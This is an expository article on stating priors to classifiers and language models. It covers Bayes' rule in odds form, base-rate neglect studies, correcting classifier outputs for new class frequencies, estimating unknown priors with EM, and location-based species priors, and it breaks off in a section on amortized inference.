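# Using stated prior information in trained classifiers and language models

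## Priors, evidence and how Bayes' rule combines them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or animal photographs into species. Its answer should depend on both the input and how common each class is among the cases it classifies. The prior, or base rate, of a class is its probability before the input is examined, and the posterior is its probability after the input is taken into account.

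The person using a classifier often knows a prior that the classifier lacks. A clinic can count how many of its patients have a disease, and a birdwatcher knows which species live nearby. A stated prior is knowledge of this kind given to the classifier at the time of use, as numbers or in words. Bayes' rule then determines the correct answer if we also know how strongly the input points to each class. For a conventional classifier, applying the rule takes a line of arithmetic. A language model receives the prior in its prompt, and we need experiments to find out whether it weighs the prior correctly.

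### Bayes' rule in odds

Suppose that 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of the women with cancer (its sensitivity) and for 9% of the women without it (its false-positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists this question at the start of a training session (*What are natural frequencies?*, 2011). 60% of them put the chance between 80% and 90%, and 19% put it at 1%.

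Counting people gives the right answer. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and nine of them, or 9.2%, have cancer.

Bayes' rule does the same job without the imaginary crowd. It says that the posterior probability of a class equals the prior probability of the class, times the probability of the observed input within that class (the likelihood), divided by the overall probability of the input. That last divisor is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class is compared with another. What remains is the odds form:

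posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one class divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 90% divided by 9%, or 10. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, which again gives a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%. If the same test were used in a group where 10% of the women had cancer, the prior odds would be 1 to 9 and the posterior odds 10 to 9, so a positive result would mean a 53% probability of cancer. The test's likelihood ratio is the same in both groups, so the probabilities differ only because the priors do.

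Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

With natural logarithms, the 1% prior contributes −4.595 and the positive test contributes +2.303. The sum, about −2.29, converts back to 9.2%. Zero on this scale means even odds, and an observation equally probable under both classes adds nothing. Logarithms make it somewhat easier to add many pieces of evidence in turn, but Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, gives a better reason for using them. They express the strength of evidence separately from the prior, so a positive mammogram adds 2.303 whatever the patient's prior probability.

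### Where a classifier keeps its prior

A neural-network classifier usually produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each one, then dividing each result by the total so that they sum to 1. The difference between two classes' logits is therefore the log of the odds between them, so the additive form of Bayes' rule applies directly to the logits. Statisticians also use "logit" for the log odds of a single probability, which equals the difference between the network's two logits when there are only two classes.

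Those scores already contain a prior. The standard training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability, and a network that does well on it approximates the posterior for its training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to split the resulting logit into terms and finds that one of them is the log of the training prior, which is the class's frequency in the training set. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) proves that, for two classes, changing the training prior while keeping the distribution of inputs within each class the same adds the same constant to every input's log posterior odds. The ranking of inputs from least to most suspicious therefore does not change.

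A trained classifier's probabilities can become wrong when class frequencies change. Suppose a network learns to read mammogram results from a data set in which half the women have cancer. For a positive result it would give odds of 10 to 1, or 91%, which is correct for that data set. In the screening programme it would still give 91%, although the true figure is 9.2%. This kind of change, in which class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same, is called label shift. It can also undo calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, 91% of the cases it puts at 91% belong to the class, but a classifier calibrated for a population with one prior can be badly miscalibrated for a population with another.

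One remedy is to calibrate the likelihood ratio instead, since it does not depend on the prior. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) sets up a classifier that outputs a log likelihood ratio, to which the user adds the log prior odds. The classifier is calibrated if learning that it gave an input a particular log likelihood ratio is itself evidence of exactly that strength. The paper notes that people usually use the class proportions of the training set as the prior, which wastes the freedom to set the prior separately.

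Discriminative classifiers, such as logistic regression and most image classifiers, learn the posterior directly and so absorb the training prior. Generative classifiers learn how inputs are distributed within each class, keep the prior as a separate term, and combine the two by Bayes' rule when an input arrives. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, illustrates the difference with stars and galaxies. A discriminative model maps an object's measurements to, say, an 80% chance of being a galaxy. A generative model learns separately what stars look like (their colours, their point-like shape, their motion across the sky) and what galaxies look like, well enough to produce new examples of either.

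The generative design seems ideal for a user who wants to state a prior, because the prior is a term the user can replace. It fell out of use for two reasons. Modelling a whole image is much harder than modelling a boundary between two kinds of image. Discriminative classifiers also have a lower best error rate, although generative ones reach theirs with less data, as Ng and Jordan found in a classic comparison summarised in *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025).

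Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative text classifiers from small language models by replacing the marker at the start of each training text with a marker for its class. To classify a new text, they ran the model once per class and chose the class whose marker made the text most probable. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and chose the class under which the noise removal worked best. On five benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data, these classifiers beat the discriminative baselines on the hardest groups or new domains. On the lowest-scoring group of a bird data set, for example, the generative classifier scored 79.4% and standard training 32.2%. On ordinary test data in an online comment classification task, however, the generative classifier scored 79.8% and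 standard training 90.6%.

The prior plays almost no part in these results. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) includes a class prior in Bayes' rule, then removes it by making the common assumption that all classes are equally frequent. Li and colleagues likewise pick the class with the highest likelihood. Restoring a real prior is simple in theory, but it can give a wrong posterior with a diffusion model, whose likelihood cannot be computed exactly. The log likelihood is instead approximated from the model's noise-removal error, and if this approximation is on the wrong scale, adding an exact log prior to it gives the wrong result. Generative classifiers also need one likelihood per class, so the computation grows with the number of classes.

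### Forms in which a prior can arrive

The cleanest stated prior is a vector of probabilities, one for each class, summing to 1. It goes into the formula as it stands.

A prior stated in a sentence is harder to use than a vector. The reader can turn "One in a hundred of these patients has the disease" into odds, and it then carries the same information as a vector. "Most patients referred here turn out to be healthy" is too vague to convert this way, because "most" could mean 51% or 99%. On the log-odds scale those are 0.04 and 4.6, a gap twice as large as the effect of the positive mammogram.

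Labelled examples can also carry a prior. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers the network learned in training. If 16 of the 20 example emails in a prompt are spam, spam may be common, or the proportion may just as well reflect how someone chose the examples. The prompt rarely contains enough information to tell which.

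Context, such as place, can also supply prior information. The European toad and the spiny toad look much alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe, so the location of a photograph is good evidence of which one it shows. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained one network to estimate how likely each species is at a given place and time, and multiplied its output by that of an ordinary image classifier. This multiplication follows from Bayes' rule if the image and the location are independent once the species is known, and if all species are equally common overall. Both assumptions can fail. A background of olive trees gives away the location, so the product counts that clue twice. If some species dominate the image classifier's training set, their frequency already affects its output and may enter a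 second time through the location network. The full formula divides by the overall class frequencies to avoid counting that frequency twice. Mac Aodha and colleagues drop the division by assuming equal frequencies, and the version of the method in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) still multiplies the two outputs without it.

### Prior weight and evidence weight

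Psychologists and economists have spent half a century measuring how people combine base rates with evidence, and their main instrument carries over to any system that outputs probabilities. It is a regression, which Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces to work by the economist David Grether in 1980:

log posterior odds = a + b × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

The experimenter sets the prior and the likelihood ratio, records the answer and estimates the three coefficients. Bayes' rule requires a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. The coefficient b, the prior weight, is how far the answer moves per unit change in the log prior odds. The coefficient c, the evidence weight, is how far it moves per unit change in the log likelihood ratio. A nonzero a is a lean towards one answer that doesn't depend on the prior or the evidence. Base-rate neglect is a prior weight below 1. Conservatism,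 people's failure to revise their beliefs far enough in response to evidence, appears as an evidence weight below 1.

Applied to the mammogram problem with a = 0, different weights give these answers:

| Prior weight b | Evidence weight c | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 24% |

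The gynaecologists who answered 1% had, in effect, ignored the test. Those who answered 80% to 90% had nearly ignored the base rate, though some may instead have given the test's sensitivity, confusing the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result. In the last two rows, mild neglect of the prior alone and heavy underweighting of both terms lead to the same 24%, so an experimenter cannot separate b from c with a single problem and has to vary the prior and the evidence independently.

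Some experimental designs separate the weight people give the evidence from b, the weight they give the prior. In a well-known demonstration of conservatism by Ward Edwards in the 1960s, people know that one bag holds 70% red chips and another 30%, and that each bag is equally likely to be the one in use. Twelve draws give eight red and four blue. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is about 97%, but most people say something near 70%. Because the prior odds are even, their logarithm is zero and b drops out. If people have no bias towards either colour, an answer of 70% implies an evidence weight of only about a quarter.

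The standard demonstration of base-rate neglect is the cab problem. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the posterior is 41%, but people tend to answer much closer to 80%. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) presents data collected in 1988 from 48 people who solved problems of this structure both as cab stories and as draws from coloured urns. For problems with one piece of evidence, the correct answer averaged 0.378, while participants' average answers were between 0.381 and 0.435 for the urn versions and between 0.601 and 0.773 for the cab versions. Ignoring the base rate entirely would have given about 0.775. The sample is small and nearly all students, but each person saw both versions, so differences between participants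 are unlikely to explain the gap. A prior weight measured on one kind of problem may not hold for another with the same arithmetic.

Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, measured both biases in the same people. They had people draw a histogram of their beliefs about the share of red chips in a bag, showed them four red chips and one blue, and had them draw again. About half of the 107 people who drew both histograms answered as if they had ignored their own prior. When the experimenters supplied a prior instead, the proportion who ignored it completely was 39%, though only 3% gave it full weight. The weight for the group as a whole rose from zero to 0.39, which is the stated prior's share in a mixture with a flat prior, not a value of b. Howe and colleagues found no clear relation between neglecting base rates and underweighting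 evidence. They also repeat the warning that experimenters usually assume people accept the base rate they are given, so someone who doubts it will look as if they had neglected it.

Studies usually find that people partially neglect the base rate, even when the problem is abstract and complete. In the experiment in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), 12.44% of predictions agreed with Bayes' rule and 5.37% ignored the base rate entirely. The average participant gave the base rate a weight of 0.45, where zero means ignoring it.

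Only some ways of presenting the numbers as frequencies help people solve these problems. After one session on natural frequencies, the counts of women used above, 87% of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists could work out the answer. Kopp found no benefit from stating the problems as relative frequencies. These results are compatible because a natural frequency, such as "nine women have cancer and test positive", already includes the base rate. A relative frequency such as "90 of every 100 women with cancer test positive" only restates the sensitivity, so the reader still has to combine it with the base rate.

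The regression is a simplification because it gives each person one evidence weight, c, for signals of every strength. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found this pattern in abstract experiments, a naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. The same people can therefore have a c above 1 in a study that uses weak evidence and below 1 in a study that uses strong evidence. The regression can also miss a mistake described by Shavit, in which people fail to allow for how often a cue occurs at all, and so judge a frequent cue to be more predictive than an equally informative rare one. Choices between two outcomes after a single cue cannot reveal this mistake, because the cue's frequency is the divisor that cancels in the odds form of Bayes' rule. Shavit proposes a rating experiment that would separate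 the two kinds of neglect, but nobody has run it yet.

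## Correcting a trained classifier for a known base rate

The mammogram classifier that gives 91% instead of 9.2% does not need retraining. Its output contains the training prior as a factor, so a user who knows that prior can divide it out and multiply by the prior of the population being tested.

### Replacing the prior

By Bayes' rule, the probability a classifier gives to a class is proportional to the likelihood of the input within that class times the class's training prior. Dividing the output by the training prior leaves something proportional to the likelihood. Multiplying that by the new prior gives something proportional to the new posterior, and a final division makes the probabilities sum to 1:

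new posterior = output × (new prior ÷ training prior), divided by the sum of this product over all classes

*Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors* (Sulc and Matas, 2018) derives the formula for image classifiers. The overall probability of an image, which is the divisor in Bayes' rule, cancels as before.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and the new priors are very different from the training priors:

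| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classifier's output | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| New prior | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| New prior ÷ training prior | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Output × ratio | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Corrected probability (divided by 0.82) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The classifier picks A before the correction and C after it. The input slightly favours A, by a likelihood ratio of 1.6, because A's output is 1.2 times its training prior and C's is only 0.75 times its own. But the new priors favour C over A by 6 to 1, which outweighs the evidence from the input.

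The correction also works on logits, where researchers call it logit adjustment. Multiplying a probability by a ratio is the same as adding the log of the ratio to the logit, so here the user adds −1.61 to A's logit, nothing to B's and 1.10 to C's, and the softmax function does the final division. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, write the adjustment as subtracting the log of the training prior and adding the log of the new one, and similar subtractions appear in corrections to language models' answer probabilities. The amounts do not depend on the input, so the user computes them once for each population. The log of the stated prior has a coefficient of exactly 1, so the corrected classifier has a prior weight of 1 by construction.

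Developers can also make the adjustment during training. Before computing the loss, the training program adds the log of each class's frequency in the training data to that class's logit, so the network doesn't have to learn the frequencies. Developers leave out this addition when the network is in use, and ideally its logits then behave as if all classes were equally common. A user can adjust them for whatever prior is stated by adding the log of each class's prior probability to its logit.

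With two classes, the correction is a multiplication of odds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) first converts the score to what it would be if sick and healthy patients were equally common, then multiplies its odds by the odds of the disease in the clinic. Suppose half of the training patients had a disease and 2% of the clinic's patients have it. An output of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 49, or 15.5%. The corrected probability passes 50% only when the original output passes 98%, so for yes-or-no decisions the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold from 50% to 98%.

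Any error in the stated prior carries over to the corrected probability. If the clinic states a base rate of 2% and the true rate is 4%, the corrected probability is 15.5% when it should be 27%.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is exact only under label shift. A disease outbreak is a reasonable example, because more of the people with a given set of symptoms now have the disease, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. According to Flores and colleagues, the assumption holds in many clinical settings because the features a doctor observes reflect an underlying condition whose frequency varies between populations. It is less suitable when the outcome follows from the features, as when a model predicts the time until some event. They suggest other methods for that case, such as survival analysis.

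The label shift assumption can fail even when the disease causes the features. Women who see a doctor about a lump may have larger tumours than women whose cancer is found in routine screening, and larger tumours are easier to see. If the test detects 90% of cancers in the first group and 60% in the screening group, with 9% false positives in both, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10 in the first group and 6.7 in the screening group. At a 1% base rate, the probability of cancer after a positive screening result is then 6.3%, but a user who keeps the first group's likelihood ratio and changes only the prior will get 9.2%.

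The outputs must also be calibrated in the training population, and neural networks are often overconfident. If a class makes up 50% of the training data and 2% of the cases in use, as before, the formula turns a calibrated output of 0.9 into 15.5%. An overconfident network might output 0.99 for the same inputs, which the formula turns into 67%. The correction increases the network's error from nine percentage points to more than 51. The error in log-odds is 2.4 both before and after, but an error of that size changes a probability more near the middle of the scale than near the ends.

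This matters in medicine because, as Flores and colleagues note, developers often train medical models on classes more balanced than those in the clinic. Flores and colleagues also work out how much calibration a user needs. With one known prior and one decision threshold, the model's probabilities have to be accurate at only one output value. If the prior could lie anywhere within a range, they have to be accurate across a corresponding range of outputs. For example, if a model was trained on balanced classes and the decision threshold is 50%, a disease prevalence between 1% and 5% corresponds to outputs between 95% and 99%. An overconfident network assigns probabilities in this range to many inputs that should get lower ones.

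Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all of a network's logits by one number, chosen on held-out data so that the correct labels get high probability. In the two-class example, dividing by about 2.1 brings 99% back to 90%. But dividing by one number cannot correct a network that gives some classes too much probability on average and others too little. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found such errors after temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their method, bias-corrected temperature scaling, therefore also adds a separate constant to each class's logit, fitted on the same held-out data.

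These constants act like log priors. If a class's logit is too high by 1 for every input, the effect is the same as overstating the log of its prior by 1, so a calibration method without the constants leaves in the error that matters most when correcting for a known base rate. Alexandari and colleagues explain that earlier work preferred plain temperature scaling because it measured calibration only on the class the network ranked first. A prior correction uses the probabilities of all the classes and can change which one ranks first.

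### The prior a network has absorbed

The formula requires the training prior, which a user can get by counting the training labels. Bhat and colleagues argue that the user should instead divide out the prior the network has actually learned, which they estimate by averaging its output probabilities over the training images. This average equals the label frequencies if the network is calibrated, but the two can differ in practice. Bhat and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 200 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest. The network was more biased towards the common classes than the label counts implied, which they attributed to overfitting.

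Bhat and colleagues then tested it on images in which all classes were equally common. Accuracy was 43.39% without correction, 48.68% with a training prior from label counts and 49.61% with the absorbed prior. Correcting with label counts therefore gave most of the gain, about five points, and the absorbed prior added about one more. Part of that last point may come from tuning, because they also used held-out data to tune a multiplier on the log of the absorbed prior, which would be 1 under Bayes' rule.

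They also prove that dividing by the absorbed prior makes the corrected outputs average out to the new prior over the new population. The proof applies to the scores before renormalisation. If the network is miscalibrated, these scores may not sum to 1 for each input, and the guarantee holds only approximately once users renormalise them.

Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, compared both estimates of the training prior on three image collections with very uneven training classes. The test classes were equally common, and the researchers gave the correction this fact as a known prior. They also tried retraining each network, drawing training images so that every class came up equally often. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

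| Training data | Uncorrected | Corrected, prior from label counts | Corrected, prior from average outputs | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 31.7 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Places365 | 25.1 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet | 34.3 | 37.4 | 37.3 | 30.0 |

Averaging the outputs instead of counting labels made a difference only on Places365, a collection of scenes, where it improved the result by five points. It also varied less across five runs, with a standard deviation of half a point compared with six points for label counts. Retraining did worse than the correction on every collection, though Sipka and colleagues retrained only once per collection. A plausible reason is that a network memorises the few images of a rare class when it sees them repeatedly.

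After bias-corrected calibration, label counts and average outputs give the same estimate on the calibration data, because fitting a constant for each class makes its average output equal its frequency there. The two estimates may still differ on other images. On CIFAR-100, Sipka and colleagues got 30.4% accuracy after this calibration with label counts, which is below the uncorrected accuracy, and 34.5% with outputs averaged over the training images. Averaging outputs takes very little computation and was never much worse, so it seems the better default.

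The absorbed prior also changes if training continues. Sulc and Matas took a network trained on uneven classes and fine-tuned it on balanced ones. Correcting for the original training prior helped for the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the network's effective prior soon moved away from it. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded classifier should therefore re-estimate its prior.

### How much a known prior is worth

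Sulc and Matas tested the formula on two species-recognition competitions. In both, the number of training images per species varies with the supply of photographs, while the validation images are balanced across species. iNaturalist 2018 has 8,142 species of plants, animals and fungi, and Fungi 2018 has nearly 1,400 species. Replacing the training prior with the known uniform one raised accuracy by 4.0 points on iNaturalist and 3.9 points on Fungi. Partway through training, the gains reached 7.4 and 4.9 points. On Webvision, a set of 2.4 million web images with many wrong labels, the gain was 1.3 points.

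A uniform prior like this one comes from how the organisers built the validation set. A birdwatcher or a clinic will usually have a prior more uneven than the training data, and the correction can then help much more. Sipka and colleagues trained a network on the balanced version of Places365 and tested it on scenes with very uneven frequencies. Supplying the true frequencies raised accuracy from 58.2% to 88.1%. Much of that gain comes from the choice of test set, because favouring the common classes is bound to raise accuracy when a few classes dominate.

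Bhat and colleagues varied the test prior on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained a network on classes of uneven frequency, then tested it with similar frequencies and with the order reversed, so that the rarest training classes became the most common. When the most common class was 50 times as frequent as the rarest, their corrected network scored 67.6% with the original order and 51.1% with the reversed order. An earlier method called Balanced Softmax, which is designed for equally common classes regardless of the test frequencies, scored 62.5% and 39.7%. The gap is widest where the training prior is most misleading, although the networks differ in more than the final correction, so the correction may not explain all of it.

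### Estimating an unknown prior

Sometimes a user knows that class frequencies have changed but not what they are now. A batch of unlabelled inputs from the new population can reveal them. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described the standard procedure in 2002. It is a case of expectation-maximisation, or EM, a general method that alternates between guessing hidden quantities and re-estimating the model from those guesses. Here the hidden quantities are the labels:

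1. Start with the training prior as the guess for the new prior.
2. Correct the classifier's output for every unlabelled input, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities for each class. The averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people outputs either 90% or 10% for "sick", and is calibrated. In a new town, 26% of people get the 90% output. The procedure starts with an estimate of 50% sick. Its second estimate is the average of the raw outputs, 30.8%. Correcting the outputs with a 30.8% prior lowers their average to 24.3%, which is the third estimate. The next two are 21.9% and 20.8%, and the procedure settles at 20%. This is correct because, if 20% of the town is sick, the 90% output goes to 90% of the sick (18% of the town) and 10% of the healthy (8%), which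 adds up to the observed 26%.

Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood EM maximizes has no local maxima below the global one. Errors in the classifier's probabilities still carry over into the results. They tested EM on retinal photographs that a pretrained network graded for diabetic eye disease. In the original data 73% of the images were healthy, and the researchers resampled the test images so that only half were. After plain temperature scaling, EM raised accuracy by 2.7 points when the training prior came from the classifier's average outputs, but lowered it by 65 points when the prior came from label counts. If the label counts disagree with the average outputs, EM finds a shift even where there is none and corrects for it. Bias-corrected calibration removed the problem, and accuracy rose by 4.6 points with either estimate of the prior.

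Bias-corrected calibration is not always safe. Sipka and colleagues found that it often made the estimated prior less accurate for networks trained on uneven classes. On ImageNet, EM gave 34.6% accuracy without calibration and 27.3% with it, compared to 34.3% for the uncorrected network. They suspect that the constants for each class overfit the held-out data. When they supplied the true new prior and took the training prior from average outputs, the same calibration left accuracy almost unchanged. The damage seems to come mainly from estimating the new prior, which users can avoid if they already know that prior.

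Another approach uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier picks each class for each true class. In the town example, a user can solve 0.26 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) directly, which gives p = 20%. With many classes and a limited sample, the solution can contain negative probabilities. On ImageNet, Sipka and colleagues found that solving the equations directly cut accuracy from 34.3% to 19.0%. Accuracy rose to 35.9% when they searched only among valid priors and used the classifier's probabilities instead of its top choices, compared with 37.3% when they used the true prior.

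Stating the true prior usually gives higher accuracy than estimating it. On a competition data set of 10,000 plant species, Sulc and Matas raised a single network's accuracy from 83.3% to 86.7% per image by estimating the prior with EM. When they combined several photographs of the same plant, the network reached 90.8%, compared with 88.5% for the winning entry, which combined 12 networks. With the true prior, it reached 93.7%. Estimating the prior can also lower accuracy, as EM did on the fungi, although adding a mild preference for priors that give every species some probability turned this loss into a gain of 1.8 points. On Webvision, every estimate they tried lowered the network's accuracy, perhaps because only about two-thirds of the training images are labelled correctly.

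Recent methods are designed to make the estimate of the priors steadier. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) puts a probability distribution over the possible priors and adjusts its shape as the estimate improves. On ImageNet with uneven training classes and very uneven test classes, this method reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for plain EM. A streaming version, which processes each image once, reached 52.2%. On CIFAR-100 the advantage mostly disappeared, and plain EM was sometimes slightly more accurate.

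*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method that first estimates the class ratios by counting the classifier's predictions on its most confident inputs. The method then takes the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, correcting each prediction with the current estimate and adding it to the count. With bias-corrected calibration on CIFAR-10, its error in the estimated class ratios was often half of EM's or less. Without such calibration, methods based on the confusion matrix often did better than both this method and EM.

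Zhang and colleagues warn that applying the estimated priors does not reliably improve a classifier. Under extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes) fell a lot. A correct prior should cause some of that fall. Average recall counts a class with three examples as heavily as one with three thousand, so treating all classes as equally common maximises it. A user who cares about rare classes should keep the corrected probabilities and set a higher penalty for missing those classes, rather than use a deliberately wrong prior, which would spoil the probabilities for every other purpose.

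### Priors that depend on place and time

For a species classifier, the right prior can differ between photographs, as with the two similar toads that live in different parts of Europe. In principle the same formula works if the user replaces the single new prior with the probability of each species at the place and date of the photograph, and still divides by the image classifier's training prior.

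That probability is difficult to estimate because people record where they saw a species, but rarely where they looked for it and failed to find it. Mac Aodha and colleagues train a network on such sightings. It turns longitude, latitude and time of year into a list of numbers, compares this list with one it has learned for each species, and gives each species a score between 0 and 1. For each sighting, training raises the observed species' score at that location and lowers the scores of all the others. It also lowers every score at a randomly chosen place and time. Training therefore treats a species as absent wherever nobody has reported it. Mac Aodha and colleagues admit that this is a very strong assumption, but it lets the location scores override unlikely answers from the image classifier.

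The network also uses the photographer's identity during training. If someone who often photographs beetles reports none on a trip, that is weak evidence that beetles were absent, and it is even weaker evidence if the photographer is a birdwatcher. The network learns each photographer's preferences to account for this, but does not need them after training.

The resulting score distorts the base rate, because sightings of any one species are much rarer than non-sightings and training gives them extra weight to compensate. If the extra weight is 10 and we ignore the random places, a species that makes up half of the sightings at some spot would score about 0.91, and one that makes up 5% would score about 0.34. The first species has 10 times as many sightings but less than 3 times the score. A user who multiplies by these scores therefore gives the difference between common and uncommon species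 less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

### When the same evidence counts twice

Multiplying by a location prior assumes that, within a species, an image's appearance does not depend on where it was taken. This assumption fails if the animals vary by region, as many birds do, or if the background indicates the location.

Suppose that the spiny toad is five times as common as the European toad at some location. A photograph taken there shows a toad that could be either, in front of olive trees, and the trees provide no information about the species beyond what the location provides. The correct odds are 5 to 1 for the spiny toad, or 83%. But an image classifier that has learned to associate olive trees with spiny toads already gives odds of 5 to 1 from the background. Multiplying these by the location prior gives 25 to 1, or 96%. The location then gets twice the weight it should, which is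 the opposite of base-rate neglect.

Overall class frequencies can also be counted twice. Suppose the European toad has four times as many photographs as the spiny toad in the image collection and four times as many records in the sightings, and users also photograph it four times as often. A new picture shows an animal whose appearance favours the spiny toad by 8 to 1, from a place where the two species occur in their overall ratio. The correct odds of a European toad are 4 to 8, a 33% chance. The image classifier already gives these odds because it learned the factor of four from its training images. Multiplying by the location network's output applies that factor again, which raises the odds to 16 to 8, a 67% chance, and wrongly makes the European toad the more likely species.

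Dividing by the training prior solves the second problem, but it cannot remove the effect of the olive trees. One option is to crop out some of the background, although regional differences in the animals would remain. Another is to raise the location prior to a power below 1, chosen using photographs with known species. This is an imperfect fix because the right power depends on how much each background reveals about the location, and the prior needs no discount for a toad on a plain white table.

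### Species lists and location as an input

A simpler way to use location is a whitelist, which lets the classifier choose only among species known to occur in the area. In the formula, this sets the prior to zero for every species off the list and leaves the rest unchanged. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (Daba, McIntosh and Mahalanobis, 2023) measured the benefit of a perfect list, though not with geographic data. It tested classifiers trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in twelve settings, such as aquatic animals or furniture, each with 5 to 25 of the classes. The classes in a setting were equally common, so the true prior was equivalent to a whitelist. Using it raised the average accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, over the twelve settings from 72.8% to 81.4%. A prior estimated from the classifier's own decisions gave 80.3%.

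On a second collection, where each setting had only three classes, using the true prior raised the accuracy of the same type of network from 73.8% to 87.6%. Shorter lists of possible classes help more, as long as they are correct. The lists in these experiments were always correct because the researchers chose which classes to include.

Real species lists contain mistakes, and leaving a species off the list gives it a prior of zero, which no photograph can overcome. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a photograph a 99.9% chance of showing a spiny toad, in a region where the only other candidate is the European toad. If the list omits the spiny toad, the corrected probability of a European toad is 100%. If the user instead gives the spiny toad a prior of one in a thousand, its corrected probability is 50%, and someone may take a second look. A list also leaves out how common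 each species is. If the classifier gives a 60% chance of a spiny toad and European toads are 19 times as common in the area, a list with both species leaves the probability at 60%, whereas the full prior reduces it to 7%.

An image network can also take the location as an input and train on both together. It does not have to assume that appearance and place are independent, so it can learn that olive trees add no information once the coordinates are given. Mac Aodha and colleagues discuss an earlier system of this kind, which also used census data and map features. Such a system needs a location for every photograph, cannot learn from sightings without pictures, and has to be fully retrained to use new location data. Networks that take a stated prior as an input instead of raw coordinates avoid some of that retraining.

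The need for a location is a limitation because many photographs lack one. When Mac Aodha and colleagues re-collected the images of an existing bird data set from the web, 40% had no location. With a separate location prior, the user can skip the multiplication for those photographs and keep the image classifier's answer. A network that takes coordinates as input needs a substitute for them, and it will handle the substitute well only if its training included photographs without a location.

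## Networks trained to accept a prior as an input

Coordinates give a classifier only an indirect hint about the prior. Developers can instead train a network to take the prior itself as an input and combine whatever prior it receives with the data. This is useful when the unknown is one or more numbers, such as the infection and recovery rates of an epidemic. It is hardly needed for a single class label, because dividing the classifier's probabilities by the training prior and multiplying by the new one already gives the exact answer. Most of the research comes from simulation-based inference, in which scientists use a simulator that generates data from parameters to infer the parameters behind real data.

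### A training prior fixed in the weights

In amortized inference, developers train a network on many simulated problems. The network can then approximate the posterior for a new problem in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the network. Training happens only once, so the computation it takes is spread over all later uses.

Suppose a network has to estimate a coin's probability of heads from ten flips. Its developers write a program that picks a probability at random between 0 and 1, simulates ten flips of a coin with that probability of heads, and records the probability and the flips. They run the program many times and train the network to predict the probability from the flips.

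The training prior is the distribution from which the program draws each coin's probability of heads. Here it is uniform, or Beta(1,1). Among the simulated coins that gave 7 heads, the average probability of heads is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.667, so the network learns to give this estimate. If a user knows that the coin is close to fair and expresses this as a Beta(20,20) prior, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the correct estimate is (7 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 0.54. The network cannot give this estimate because its only input is the flips, and the same flips always produce 0.667.

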